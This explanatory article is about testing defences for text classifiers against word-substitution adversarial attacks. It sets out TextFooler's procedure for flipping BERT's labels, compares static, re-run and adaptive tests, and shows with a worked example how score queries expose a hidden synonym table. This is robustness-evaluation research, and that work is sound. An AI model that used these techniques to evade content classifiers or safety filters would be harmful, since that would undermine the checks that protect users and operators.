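# Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in testing defences for text classifiers, and the problem of hidden substitution sets

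## How text classifiers are attacked and what the attacker may know

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative for a film review, or one of four news topics. Most classifiers are now neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. For each new text, the network computes a confidence score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score.

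Small edits can change that prediction. A word-substitution attack looks for replacement words that change a classifier's label but keep the text's meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give an example from film reviews. Their classifier correctly labelled as negative the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The label became positive when "contrived situations" was replaced with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.

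Researchers have proposed many defences. Some retrain the classifier on altered texts, some correct or replace suspicious words before classification, and some classify several reworded copies of the text and choose the label by vote. Researchers usually score a defence by attacking the defended classifier and counting how often its label stays right. That count depends on the attack, and therefore on what the attack's designer knew.

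Good test scores are hardest to interpret for defences that contain their own word lists. A substitution set is the list of replacements that an attack or a defence permits for each word, and attacker and defender may each have one. A hidden-set defence is one that its designers test on the assumption that the attacker does not know its substitution set. A good score for such a defence can mean that it works, or that the attack did not include the words that would have beaten it.

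### One attack, step by step

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler became a common benchmark for later attacks and defences. In its setting, the attacker can send the classifier any text and see the label and confidence scores, but cannot see the network's design, parameters or training data. Attacks that use the scores to guide their search are called score-based, while label-only attacks use just the predicted label.

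TextFooler begins by finding the words on which the prediction hangs. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the confidence in the correct label drops. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the classifier's confidence in the correct label $Y$ on the text $X$. The importance of word $w_i$ is then

$$I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i),$$

where $X \setminus w_i$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone flips the label, the rise in the new label's score counts as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the film review above gets 0.92 for "negative". Without "contrived" it gets 0.61, so that word has an importance of 0.31. Without "characters" it still gets 0.90, and the importance is only 0.02. The attack ignores function words such as "the" and starts with the most important word that remains.

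TextFooler gathers up to 50 candidate replacements for that word by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms, and accepts only words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A candidate must also be the same part of speech as the original word, and the sentence containing it must stay close enough to the sentence with the original word, as measured by a separate network that turns sentences into vectors.

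The attack then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and goes on to the next word in the ranking. If it reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the label, the attack has failed on that text.

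The attack seldom fails. One target was BERT, a language model that Google researchers had pre-trained on large amounts of text and that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6.1 per cent of the words, using about 1,134 queries per text. On the short news items in AG's News, it reduced accuracy from 94.2 to 12.5 per cent but had to change 22 per cent of the words.

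Jin and colleagues asked human judges whether the altered texts kept their meaning. For 100 film reviews altered to fool an older type of network, the judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92 per cent of the time. A few of the attacks counted as successes may therefore have changed the text's correct label.

Other standard attacks work in much the same way but use different candidate replacements. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced PWWS, which swaps in synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, includes a version of PWWS. *TextBugger* (2018) mixes misspellings with word replacements, and its attack fooled commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) takes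 its candidates from BERT, which uses the whole sentence to predict words that fit the position. A defence that neutralises the neighbours in one set of word vectors may therefore do little against a WordNet synonym and nothing against a typo.

### What the scores measure

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly and an attacker then flips 72 of those 90, its accuracy under attack is 18 per cent. This is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to change them. The attack success rate is the share of the initially correct texts that the attacker flips, here 72 out of 90, or 80 per cent. The two numbers do not add up to 100 because the ten texts that the classifier got wrong from the start lower its accuracy but are left out of the success rate. Published figures usually fit this convention. Jin and colleagues report that one network's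 accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 96.0 to 2.1 per cent, with a success rate of 97.8 per cent, which is the 93.9-point fall divided by 96.0.

A classifier's true robustness is the share of texts on which the label stays right under every permitted change. Neither number measures this, because nobody can check every change. A 20-word review with ten replaceable words and ten candidates for each has $11^{10}$ versions, about 26 billion. TextFooler made 166 queries on average against BERT on film reviews of that length. Its search is guided, so this comparison makes the attack look somewhat weaker than it is, but it may still have missed changes that would flip some of the 18 surviving texts in the example. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness for the same permitted changes.

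A tester can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a text as safe only if it survives all of them. If the classifier still labels 18 texts correctly under one attack and 25 under another, but only 11 under both, the tester reports 11. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend this per-example count over picking the single best attack.

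Recent measurements show how loose the bound can be. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports three score-based attacks on the same undefended BERT classifier of short film reviews, which labelled 84.24 per cent of the unaltered texts correctly. Accuracy fell to 59.76 per cent under A2T, 36.49 per cent under BAE and 19.51 per cent under the paper's own attack, GAversary, which evolves a population of edited texts and favours those closest to changing the classifier's label. A tester who had only A2T would have credited the classifier with three times the robustness measured with GAversary. The accuracy of an older convolutional network fell further, from 76.83 to 5.82 per cent.

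Part of that gap comes from GAversary's looser rules. It changed about a fifth of the words, while the other two attacks on BERT changed 12 to 14 per cent. It sets no limit on part of speech or sentence similarity, and some of its edits damage the text ("the" became "per" in several cases). The newest attack is also not always the strongest. On AG's News, GAversary only reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.14 to 73.17 per cent, whereas TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of another BERT, fine-tuned on the same kind of news items, to 12.5 per cent while changing more words. These networks are small by the standards of 2026, but they are still the ones usually used to test text defences, and they are still easy to fool without a defence.

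### Static, re-run and adaptive tests

There are three ways to attack a defended classifier, and they differ in what the attacker can query and what the attacker knows.

| Test | System that the attack queries | What the attacker knows about the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The undefended model | Nothing, not even that it exists |
| Re-run | The defended system | Only the answers that the system returns |
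| Adaptive | The defended system, sometimes also a private copy | How it works, plus whatever else the threat model concedes |

In a static test, the attacker makes adversarial texts once, against the undefended model (the same classifier without the defence). The tester then runs the defended model on those texts, so the attacker cannot adapt them to the defence. Adversarial texts are fitted to the model used in the search, and another model may classify them correctly even if it has no defence. Jin and colleagues took adversarial IMDB reviews that had fooled one of three undefended networks and gave them to the other two. The other networks classified between 74.9 and 90.2 per cent of them correctly.

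In a re-run test, the attacker runs a standard attack afresh against the defended system, using that system's own scores to guide the search. Some papers call this targeted or dynamic evaluation. For example, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial film reviews, then attacked the retrained model with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent, a small but real gain against that attack.

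A re-run attack can still fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. TextFooler relies on a ranking of words that it computes from the classifier's confidence scores. When Jin and colleagues changed only this step, choosing words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5 to 68.3 per cent, although the classifier had the same weaknesses in both runs. A defence that made the confidence scores erratic could disrupt the ranking in a similar way and gain much of that 57-point difference, while every damaging substitution remained available to an attacker who searched differently. Carlini and colleagues note more generally that existing attacks and their default settings suit the systems for which researchers tuned them, and may work badly on a new defence.

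Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the defender's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and it must not restrict the attacker too much. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which a designer assumes that the enemy knows the mechanism. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that queries cannot extract it.

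The word "adaptive" can mislead, because the text literature also uses it for attacks that adjust their search based on past results, without using any knowledge of a defence. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) presents an "adaptive score-based attack and defense" for sentiment classifiers. The attack keeps a dictionary of substitutions, scores each one by how well it flips labels, and adjusts the scores according to past successes and failures. After 2,000 earlier attacks, it needed an average of 27.49 queries per text instead of 29.11.

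The companion defence uses such a dictionary to reverse suspicious substitutions, then takes a majority vote over the resulting versions. Enhos and colleagues tested it on adversarial texts from their trials of TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger on the undefended model, which is a static test in the terms used here. On the TextFooler texts, the defended classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.4 out of 100. Enhos and colleagues had expected a good result there because they had gathered the dictionary with a modified TextFooler. An attacker who knew of the dictionary could avoid the pairs in it, but the test did not cover this tactic because its texts predate the defence.

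### Where the demand for adaptive attacks comes from

Researchers first learned to insist on adaptive attacks in image classification, after a series of defences failed. There the attacker makes small changes to pixels instead of swapping words.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors, programs meant to flag altered images so that the system can reject them. The paper used three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, as in a static test. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how its designers trained it, but has to train a substitute detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and its parameters. Attacks aimed at the detectors defeated all ten, and six did worse than their designers believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker.

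Two of the detectors scored well in static tests but failed against attacks aimed at them. One adds an extra class, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5 per cent of images made against the unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the protected network and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger on average. The other detector was a separate network with 98 per cent accuracy in the static test. To beat it, they had to write a new function that combined the classifier and detector into one target, and the attack again succeeded every time.

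Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

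One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random before classification. Its designers' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8 per cent accuracy, and they had dismissed a broader attack over the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, and their claims held up.

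Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented all thirteen. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adapting attacks to defences cannot be automated.

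An adaptive test still gives only an upper bound on robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on how hard the tester tried. The broader record of defences has not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences being proposed and then broken, and finds none that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle images as well as text. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it lowers ordinary accuracy and gives little protection against kinds of change not included in the training.

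## A retrained model with no defence passes a static test

In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier, attacked it and saved the adversarial texts. They then retrained the same classifier, changing only the random seed. The second classifier had no defence, so a sound test of defences should rate it no better than the first, but it scored far higher on the static test, which reused the saved texts.

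They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pre-trained on more text, to label film reviews as positive or negative, using SST-2, a dataset of single sentences, and IMDB. They then attacked each fine-tuned model with TextFooler and PWWS on all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences and on 488 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, since attacking every review would have taken too long. They kept the results as fixed test sets and fine-tuned each model twice more on the same data with new random seeds. The new seeds changed only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

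The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the original models the static and re-run scores are the same by construction.

| Data | Model | Unaltered texts | TextFooler, static | TextFooler, re-run | PWWS, static | PWWS, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT, original | 92.04 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 19.17 | 19.17 |
| SST-2 | BERT, new seed 1 | 91.10 | 45.36 | 3.46 | 44.98 | 18.73 |
| SST-2 | BERT, new seed 2 | 90.94 | 45.80 | 2.97 | 45.63 | 20.26 |
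| SST-2 | RoBERTa, original | 94.45 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 25.48 | 25.48 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa, new seed 1 | 94.29 | 41.63 | 5.82 | 50.47 | 31.03 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa, new seed 2 | 93.85 | 40.91 | 9.34 | 50.69 | 32.13 |
| IMDB | BERT, original | 97.34 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 23.36 | 23.36 |
| IMDB | BERT, new seed 1 | 96.72 | 76.64 | 1.64 | 69.88 | 25.61 |
| IMDB | BERT, new seed 2 | 97.13 | 76.23 | 2.46 | 65.78 | 30.12 |
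| IMDB | RoBERTa, original | 97.75 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 15.98 | 15.98 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa, new seed 1 | 97.54 | 77.46 | 3.48 | 65.57 | 27.46 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa, new seed 2 | 97.34 | 76.64 | 2.87 | 73.36 | 17.21 |

The first reseeded BERT correctly labelled 374 of the 488 IMDB texts on TextFooler's old texts, and 8 when TextFooler attacked it afresh. The static score is 19 to 75 points higher than the re-run score for every reseeded model under both attacks. A reader who saw only the static scores would conclude that these models had a strong defence.

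### Why the old texts stop working

TextFooler stops at the first substitution that flips the label, so its texts end up only just on the wrong side of the attacked model's decision boundary, the dividing line between texts that get one label and texts that get the other. Write $g_A(x)$ for the attacked model's confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in the other label. If the attack succeeds at its $k$-th substitution, then

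$$g_A(x_{k-1}) \ge 0 > g_A(x_k).$$

The final text is therefore past the boundary by no more than the effect of one word. A reseeded model $B$ labels that text correctly whenever

$$g_B(x_k) - g_A(x_k) > |g_A(x_k)|,$$

and since the right-hand side is usually small, a modest disagreement between the two models is enough. With invented numbers, the attacked model's confidence in "negative" might fall from 0.92 to 0.71, 0.54 and then 0.46, where the attack stops. The reseeded model might give the same text 0.60. A static test counts this as a success for the reseeded model. A re-run attack would try another word, and the confidence might drop to 0.44.

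In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on adversarial versions of SST-2 sentences, and its accuracy on ordinary test sentences was about 15 per cent. They then restored the last word that the attack had changed in each sentence, which put the sentence back in its correct class. Training on these sentences instead gave an accuracy of about 93 per cent.

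Early stopping is probably only part of the explanation. The attack also chooses words using one model's confidence scores, so it tends to pick words on which that model is unusually weak, and a model trained with a different seed may not share that weakness. Si and colleagues offer the shifted boundary as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

The effect was smaller on SST-2 than on IMDB. The first reseeded BERT correctly labelled at least 76 per cent of the IMDB texts that the original BERT got wrong under TextFooler, but only 42 per cent of such texts in SST-2. This may be because SST-2 sentences are short, averaging 17 words according to Zhu and colleagues. One substitution is a large change to a sentence of that length and may move it well past both models' decision boundaries.

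Researchers have seen the same effect with other networks. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested whether adversarial texts made against one undefended classifier also fooled others, using 63 classifiers. On AG's News with PWWS, 39.6 per cent of the texts that fooled one member of the BERT family also fooled another. The family includes BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, so this figure mixes the effect of the seed with differences between models. Texts made against LSTMs, an older type of network, fooled the BERT family 19 per cent of the time, so an undefended BERT would score about 81 per cent in a static test built from successful attacks on an LSTM.

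### Reseeding as a control

A defence's gain in a static test means little until it is compared with the gain from reseeding alone. Suppose a team reports that its defended BERT gets 80 per cent on the IMDB texts that TextFooler made against the original model, up from 3.48. The gain is more than 76 points, but a new seed with no defence gives 73 of them, which leaves between 3 and 4 points that could be due to the defence. The two reseeded RoBERTa models differ by almost 8 points on the static PWWS test for IMDB, so a single reseeded model is a poor control for a difference of 3 or 4 points.

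Yuan and colleagues used a similar control. They trained each target model twice with different random starting values, made adversarial texts against one copy and counted how many fooled the other. They subtracted this share, which they call the base transferability rate, from the rate for any other source model. The subtraction can change which target the texts appear to transfer to better. Suppose 70 per cent of a source model's texts fool model A and 50 per cent fool model B. If the base rate is 90 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, the texts fall 20 points short of the base rate for A but only 10 points short for B.

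Their results also show that a new seed is sometimes too weak a control. Under PWWS on AG's News, changing how the model splits text into units (characters, parts of words or whole words) moved the transfer rate a further 28.6 points from the base rate on average, and changing the network architecture moved it 19.7 points. Under a second attack, which uses a genetic algorithm, the same changes moved it only 3.0 and 1.8 points. A defence that reads text character by character could therefore score well in a static test because of its input format, so the right control is an undefended model with the same format. Reseeding is not a control for a defence that rewrites the input and leaves the network unchanged, such as frequency-guided word substitution. A fair comparison for such a defence would be random rewriting of the same size, since almost any change may push a text back across a decision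 boundary it has barely crossed.

*destroR* (2025), which tests adversarial training for classifiers of Bangla text, uses a single random seed throughout and lists this as a limitation. *MixAT* (2025), which covers adversarial training for larger language models, repeats both training and attack generation with several seeds to measure how much the results vary.

### Data augmentation under the two tests

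Si and colleagues had most reason to re-examine adversarial data augmentation, the retraining on adversarial texts that Jin and colleagues had also tried. Several earlier papers had reported that it works. Si and colleagues surveyed the literature and found seven papers that used what they call "static evaluation", including Ren et al.'s paper on PWWS, and six that used "dynamic evaluation", their name for a re-run test. Many of the papers did not state which test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email some of the researchers to find out.

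Augmentation did little in the re-run tests. The last column of the table below gives the range of re-run scores across four undefended copies of each model: the three in the first table and the baseline for augmentation.

| Model and data | Attack | Baseline | With augmentation | Range of four undefended copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.83 | 27.18 | 14.83–20.26 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 2.97 | 9.01 | 2.97–5.66 |
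| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.18 | 25.82 | 23.36–30.12 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.64 | 3.07 | 1.64–3.48 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.39 | 25.26 | 25.48–32.13 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.44 | 9.67 | 3.29–9.34 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.07 | 24.80 | 15.98–28.07 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 6.35 | 12.50 | 1.84–6.35 |

Augmentation beat the best undefended copy in four of the eight comparisons, once by only a third of a point. In the other four, its score was within the range of the undefended copies or slightly worse. So the choice of seed affects re-run tests too, though much less than static ones.

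Si and colleagues conclude that augmentation is generally ineffective and that earlier papers found otherwise mainly because they used static tests. The claim about static tests is plausible, but it rests on the reseeding experiment, because they publish no static scores for their augmented models. The claim that augmentation is generally ineffective is a little too strong. Zhu and colleagues also re-ran TextFooler against an augmented BERT, and augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 32.8 to 46.7 per cent on SST-2 and from 30.7 to 34.6 per cent on IMDB. Their attack could change at most 15 per cent of the words on SST-2 and 10 per cent on IMDB. These tighter limits probably explain why even their undefended model did so much better than Si and colleagues' model. Augmentation seems to give some protection when the attack is tightly limited. Zhu and colleagues add that it works only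 when the added texts come from the same attack method as the test, and their gains on SST-2 were smaller against two other attacks, at 3.5 points for TextBugger and 1.4 for BAE.

An obvious remedy is to generate new adversarial texts during training as the model's decision boundary moves. The evidence is mixed. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), generating new texts in every epoch gradually lowered the attack's success rate. But when Si and colleagues combined this approach with their own defence, using RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy under PWWS fell from 41.85 to 28.78 per cent. They suspect that the adversarial texts generated in the first epochs, when the model is only half-trained, are too easy to be useful.

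Their own defence adds blended examples to augmentation. It takes two training texts, averages their internal representations and labels in random proportions, and trains on the result. One version raised BERT's re-run accuracy on IMDB from 24.18 to 60.86 per cent under PWWS and from 1.64 to 17.42 per cent under TextFooler. These gains are large, but both were standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the blending. The reseeded BERT models, which had no defence, scored 69.88 and 65.78 per cent on the static PWWS test. A reader who overlooked the difference between static and re-run tests would rank them above the defended model.

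### What a static test can still measure

Some attackers cannot query their target. A spammer may have no access to a company's filter before sending a message, and may have to prepare it using a home-made classifier. A static test directly measures whether such texts transfer, meaning that they still work on the target. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) runs both static and adaptive tests to separate this question from whether a model withstands attackers who can query it.

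The result of a static test depends heavily on how the attacker prepares. An attacker who knows there will be only one try has no reason to stop changing a text as soon as one model misclassifies it. Yuan and colleagues looked for substitutions that would work on models they had not queried. They averaged the scores of six different networks, measured across the training data how far each synonym swap moved that average away from the correct label, and ranked the swaps. Their attacker applies the highest-ranked swaps to a text, changing up to 30 per cent of the words, without querying the target model.

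| Attack | Queries per text, AG's News | Success, all 63 models | Success, BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked swaps | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% |
| PWWS, re-run | 176 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, re-run | 381 | 82.4% | 65.5% |

The ranked swaps did as well as PWWS, which had queried every model it attacked. The test may explain part of that success, since the six networks belonged to the same pool of 63 and all had the same training data. But in a second trial, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the swaps succeeded on 68 to 74 per cent of texts against three models outside the pool, about the same as a re-run TextFooler. Some of the swaps also damage the text, for example by putting "Chairman Bush" in a news item.

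A static test that reuses texts TextFooler made against another model therefore understates the threat even from an attacker who cannot query the target. To measure that threat, a tester needs texts built to transfer, made against several models and with some margin past the decision boundary. The resulting score holds only while attackers cannot query the target. Against the BERT family, the genetic algorithm used about 498 queries per text and succeeded twice as often as the ranked swaps.

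## A hidden synonym table, worked through with numbers

A re-run attack queries the defended system, so it avoids the main fault of a static test. It can still overstate robustness if the attacker's replacement list contains only words the defence already neutralises. This can easily happen with defences that replace each word with a representative of its synonym group before classification.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such defence, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM). It puts a fixed lookup table, called an encoder, in front of an ordinary classifier. If the table has "clever" and "smart" in one group, the classifier receives the same input for both.

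Write $c(w)$ for the representative of word $w$, $c(x)$ for the text $x$ with every word replaced by its representative, and $f$ for the classifier behind the table. If an attacker turns $x = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ into $x' = (w'_1, \dots, w'_n)$, then

$$c(w'_i) = c(w_i) \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(c(x')) = f(c(x)).$$

The attacker cannot change the label by swapping words within their groups, however many words are swapped. Few text defences have a guarantee this strong, but it does not cover swaps between groups.

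### Building the groups

Wang and colleagues measure similarity with GloVe, a public set of word vectors, after counter-fitting it so that antonyms no longer count as close. The neighbours of a word $w$ are the $k$ closest words, as long as their Euclidean distance from $w$ is below a limit $\delta$. The published settings are $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least frequent and skips any word that already has a representative. If a word has none, the algorithm gives it the representative of its closest neighbour that has one. If no neighbour has one, the word becomes its own representative. In both cases, the algorithm then assigns the word's representative to every neighbour that still lacks one.

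Suppose, with invented distances, that "smart" comes first, and that "clever" is 0.3 away from it and "shrewd" is 0.6 away. "Smart" becomes the representative of both itself and "clever". "Shrewd" is too far from "smart", but it is only 0.4 from "clever", so when its turn comes it gets the same representative as "clever", which is "smart". If "slick" is more than 0.5 from all three, it stays outside the group.

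Groups can therefore contain words that are further apart than $\delta$. A word that lies between two groups joins only one, so it may also be separated from a word in the other that is well within $\delta$ of it. The visiting order determines which words this affects. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the whole dictionary instead of sorting it by frequency, accuracy under attack was poor, though still better than with retraining on adversarial texts. Sorting only the most frequent words recovered most of the loss; 400 words were enough for BERT and 5,000 for the older networks.

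Once the table is fixed, they train the classifier in the usual way on the original texts, with the encoder in front of it. Training involves no adversarial texts or changes to the network. The table depends only on the dictionary and the dataset.

Merging words discards information, and the encoder lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points across four kinds of network and three datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that classifiers tolerate lost information well. They report that replacing a random 10 per cent of the words in news items with arbitrary dictionary words lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 2.4 per cent.

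### The reported results and the attackers' word list

Wang and colleagues attacked 200 texts each from IMDB, AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. The three attacks were PWWS, a genetic algorithm, and a greedy search that repeatedly makes the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the "attacked" columns show the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks.

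| Data | Model | No defence, unaltered | No defence, attacked | Retrained on adversarial texts, attacked | SEM, unaltered | SEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 92.3 | 24.5 | 34.4 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 88.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 86.8 | 66.4 |
| AG's News | BERT | 94.6 | 58.5 | 71.5 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| AG's News | Convolutional | 92.3 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |
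| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 77.7 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 76.2 | 66.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 68.4 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 65.8 | 49.4 |

These are large gains. Wang and colleagues generated the adversarial texts on the target models "with or without defense", so the attacks on SEM ran through the encoder. They also ran a static test on AG's News, with similar results. The encoded BERT scored 90.0 to 90.5 per cent on texts made against the undefended BERT and 88.5 per cent on texts made against the encoded model itself. The gap was about 7 points for the convolutional network, compared with 19 to 75 points for the reseeded models of the previous section.

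The encoder never raised BERT's score on static texts made against the three older networks. BERT scored between 90.5 and 93.5 per cent without a defence, and 90.5 or 91.0 per cent with the encoder.

The weak point of the re-run test is the attackers' word list. "For fair comparison", Wang and colleagues built every method's synonym set from the same counter-fitted GloVe vectors they had used for the encoder. For PWWS, this meant replacing WordNet with the defender's own source. According to their conference slides, they wanted to align the synonym set with earlier work. Using the same vectors makes the attacks comparable with one another, but it also means that many of the attackers' candidates belong to the same group as the word they replace, and the encoder cancels those swaps by construction.

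The scores fit this explanation. The encoded BERT got 89.3 per cent on IMDB under all three attacks, although the attacks search in different ways. The loss from 89.5 is less than one text in 200. If almost no candidate swap takes a word out of its group, every search fails in the same way, because the classifier keeps receiving the same input. The convolutional network lost about 15 to 20 points on the same reviews, so some swaps crossed between groups, probably where the algorithm had separated close neighbours.

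The list also seems to have been narrow. On AG's News, the strongest of the three attacks reduced the undefended BERT's accuracy to 58.5 per cent, whereas TextFooler had reduced that of Jin and colleagues' BERT to 12.5 per cent. If the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so SEM's maximum distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. TextFooler's looser minimum similarity of 0.7 would then allow candidates up to a distance of 0.77, well beyond the direct neighbours that SEM uses.

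Wang and colleagues also chose the values of $k$ and $\delta$ that did best on IMDB under these same attacks. They did not try an attack designed to leave the groups, and other researchers could not easily try one until SEM's code was public. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020), which proposes choosing synonyms at random instead, had to copy SEM's published scores because the code was not yet available.

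SEM's designers never claimed that the table was secret, and they published the method for building it. SEM still counts as a hidden-set defence here because none of the attacks in the test used the table.

### A two-word example

A very small classifier shows what such a test can miss. It takes a review of the form "clever and moving", adds the weights of the two adjectives and subtracts 1.0 to get a score. If the score is positive, it labels the review positive.

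| First word | Weight | Second word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 2.0 | moving | 1.5 |
| smart | 1.8 | touching | 1.4 |
| shrewd | −0.5 | stirring | −1.0 |
| slick | 0.2 | emotional | 0.3 |

"Clever and moving" scores $2.0 + 1.5 - 1.0 = 2.5$, which is positive. The attacker may replace each adjective with any other in its column. A static attacker searches the undefended model for the most damaging pair and picks "shrewd and stirring", which scores $-0.5 - 1.0 - 1.0 = -2.5$.

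Now the defender adds a hidden table. It maps "clever", "smart" and "shrewd" to "smart", and "moving", "touching" and "stirring" to "touching". It leaves "slick" and "emotional" unchanged. The table turns "shrewd and stirring" into "smart and touching", which the classifier scores at $1.8 + 1.4 - 1.0 = 2.2$, so the attack fails. The wide margin past the decision boundary did not help, because the table cancelled both changes.

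Each cell below gives the score without the table and then with it.

| | moving | touching | stirring | emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 2.5 → 2.2 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| smart | 2.3 → 2.2 | 2.2 → 2.2 | −0.2 → 2.2 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| shrewd | 0.0 → 2.2 | −0.1 → 2.2 | −2.5 → 2.2 | −1.2 → 1.1 |
| slick | 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 | −1.8 → 0.6 | −0.5 → −0.5 |

The table reduces the number of combinations that fail to get a positive score from 8 of 16 to one, but an attacker needs only one. That one, "slick and emotional", scores $0.2 + 0.3 - 1.0 = -0.5$ with or without the table, so the classifier is not robust on this review in either case.

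An attacker who can read the scores can succeed with TextFooler's greedy, word-by-word search, without knowing the table or even that there is one.

| Query | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clever and moving | 2.2 |
| 2 | smart and moving | 2.2 |
| 3 | shrewd and moving | 2.2 |
| 4 | slick and moving | 0.6 |
| 5 | slick and touching | 0.6 |
| 6 | slick and stirring | 0.6 |
| 7 | slick and emotional | −0.5 |

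The attack succeeds by the seventh query, counting the one for the original text, and sooner if the attacker tries "emotional" before "touching" or "stirring". The failed queries also reveal which words the defence treats as the same. "Smart" and "shrewd" leave the score at exactly 2.2, so they are grouped with "clever". Queries 4 to 6 show in the same way that "moving", "touching" and "stirring" are grouped together.

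This was an ordinary re-run attack, and it succeeded because "slick" and "emotional" were on the attacker's list. Without those two words, the list matches the table and allows only nine combinations, all of which score 2.2. Any search over those nine would fail, however long it ran, and the tester would report that the defence had held every time. Wang and colleagues' test on IMDB with BERT came close to this situation.

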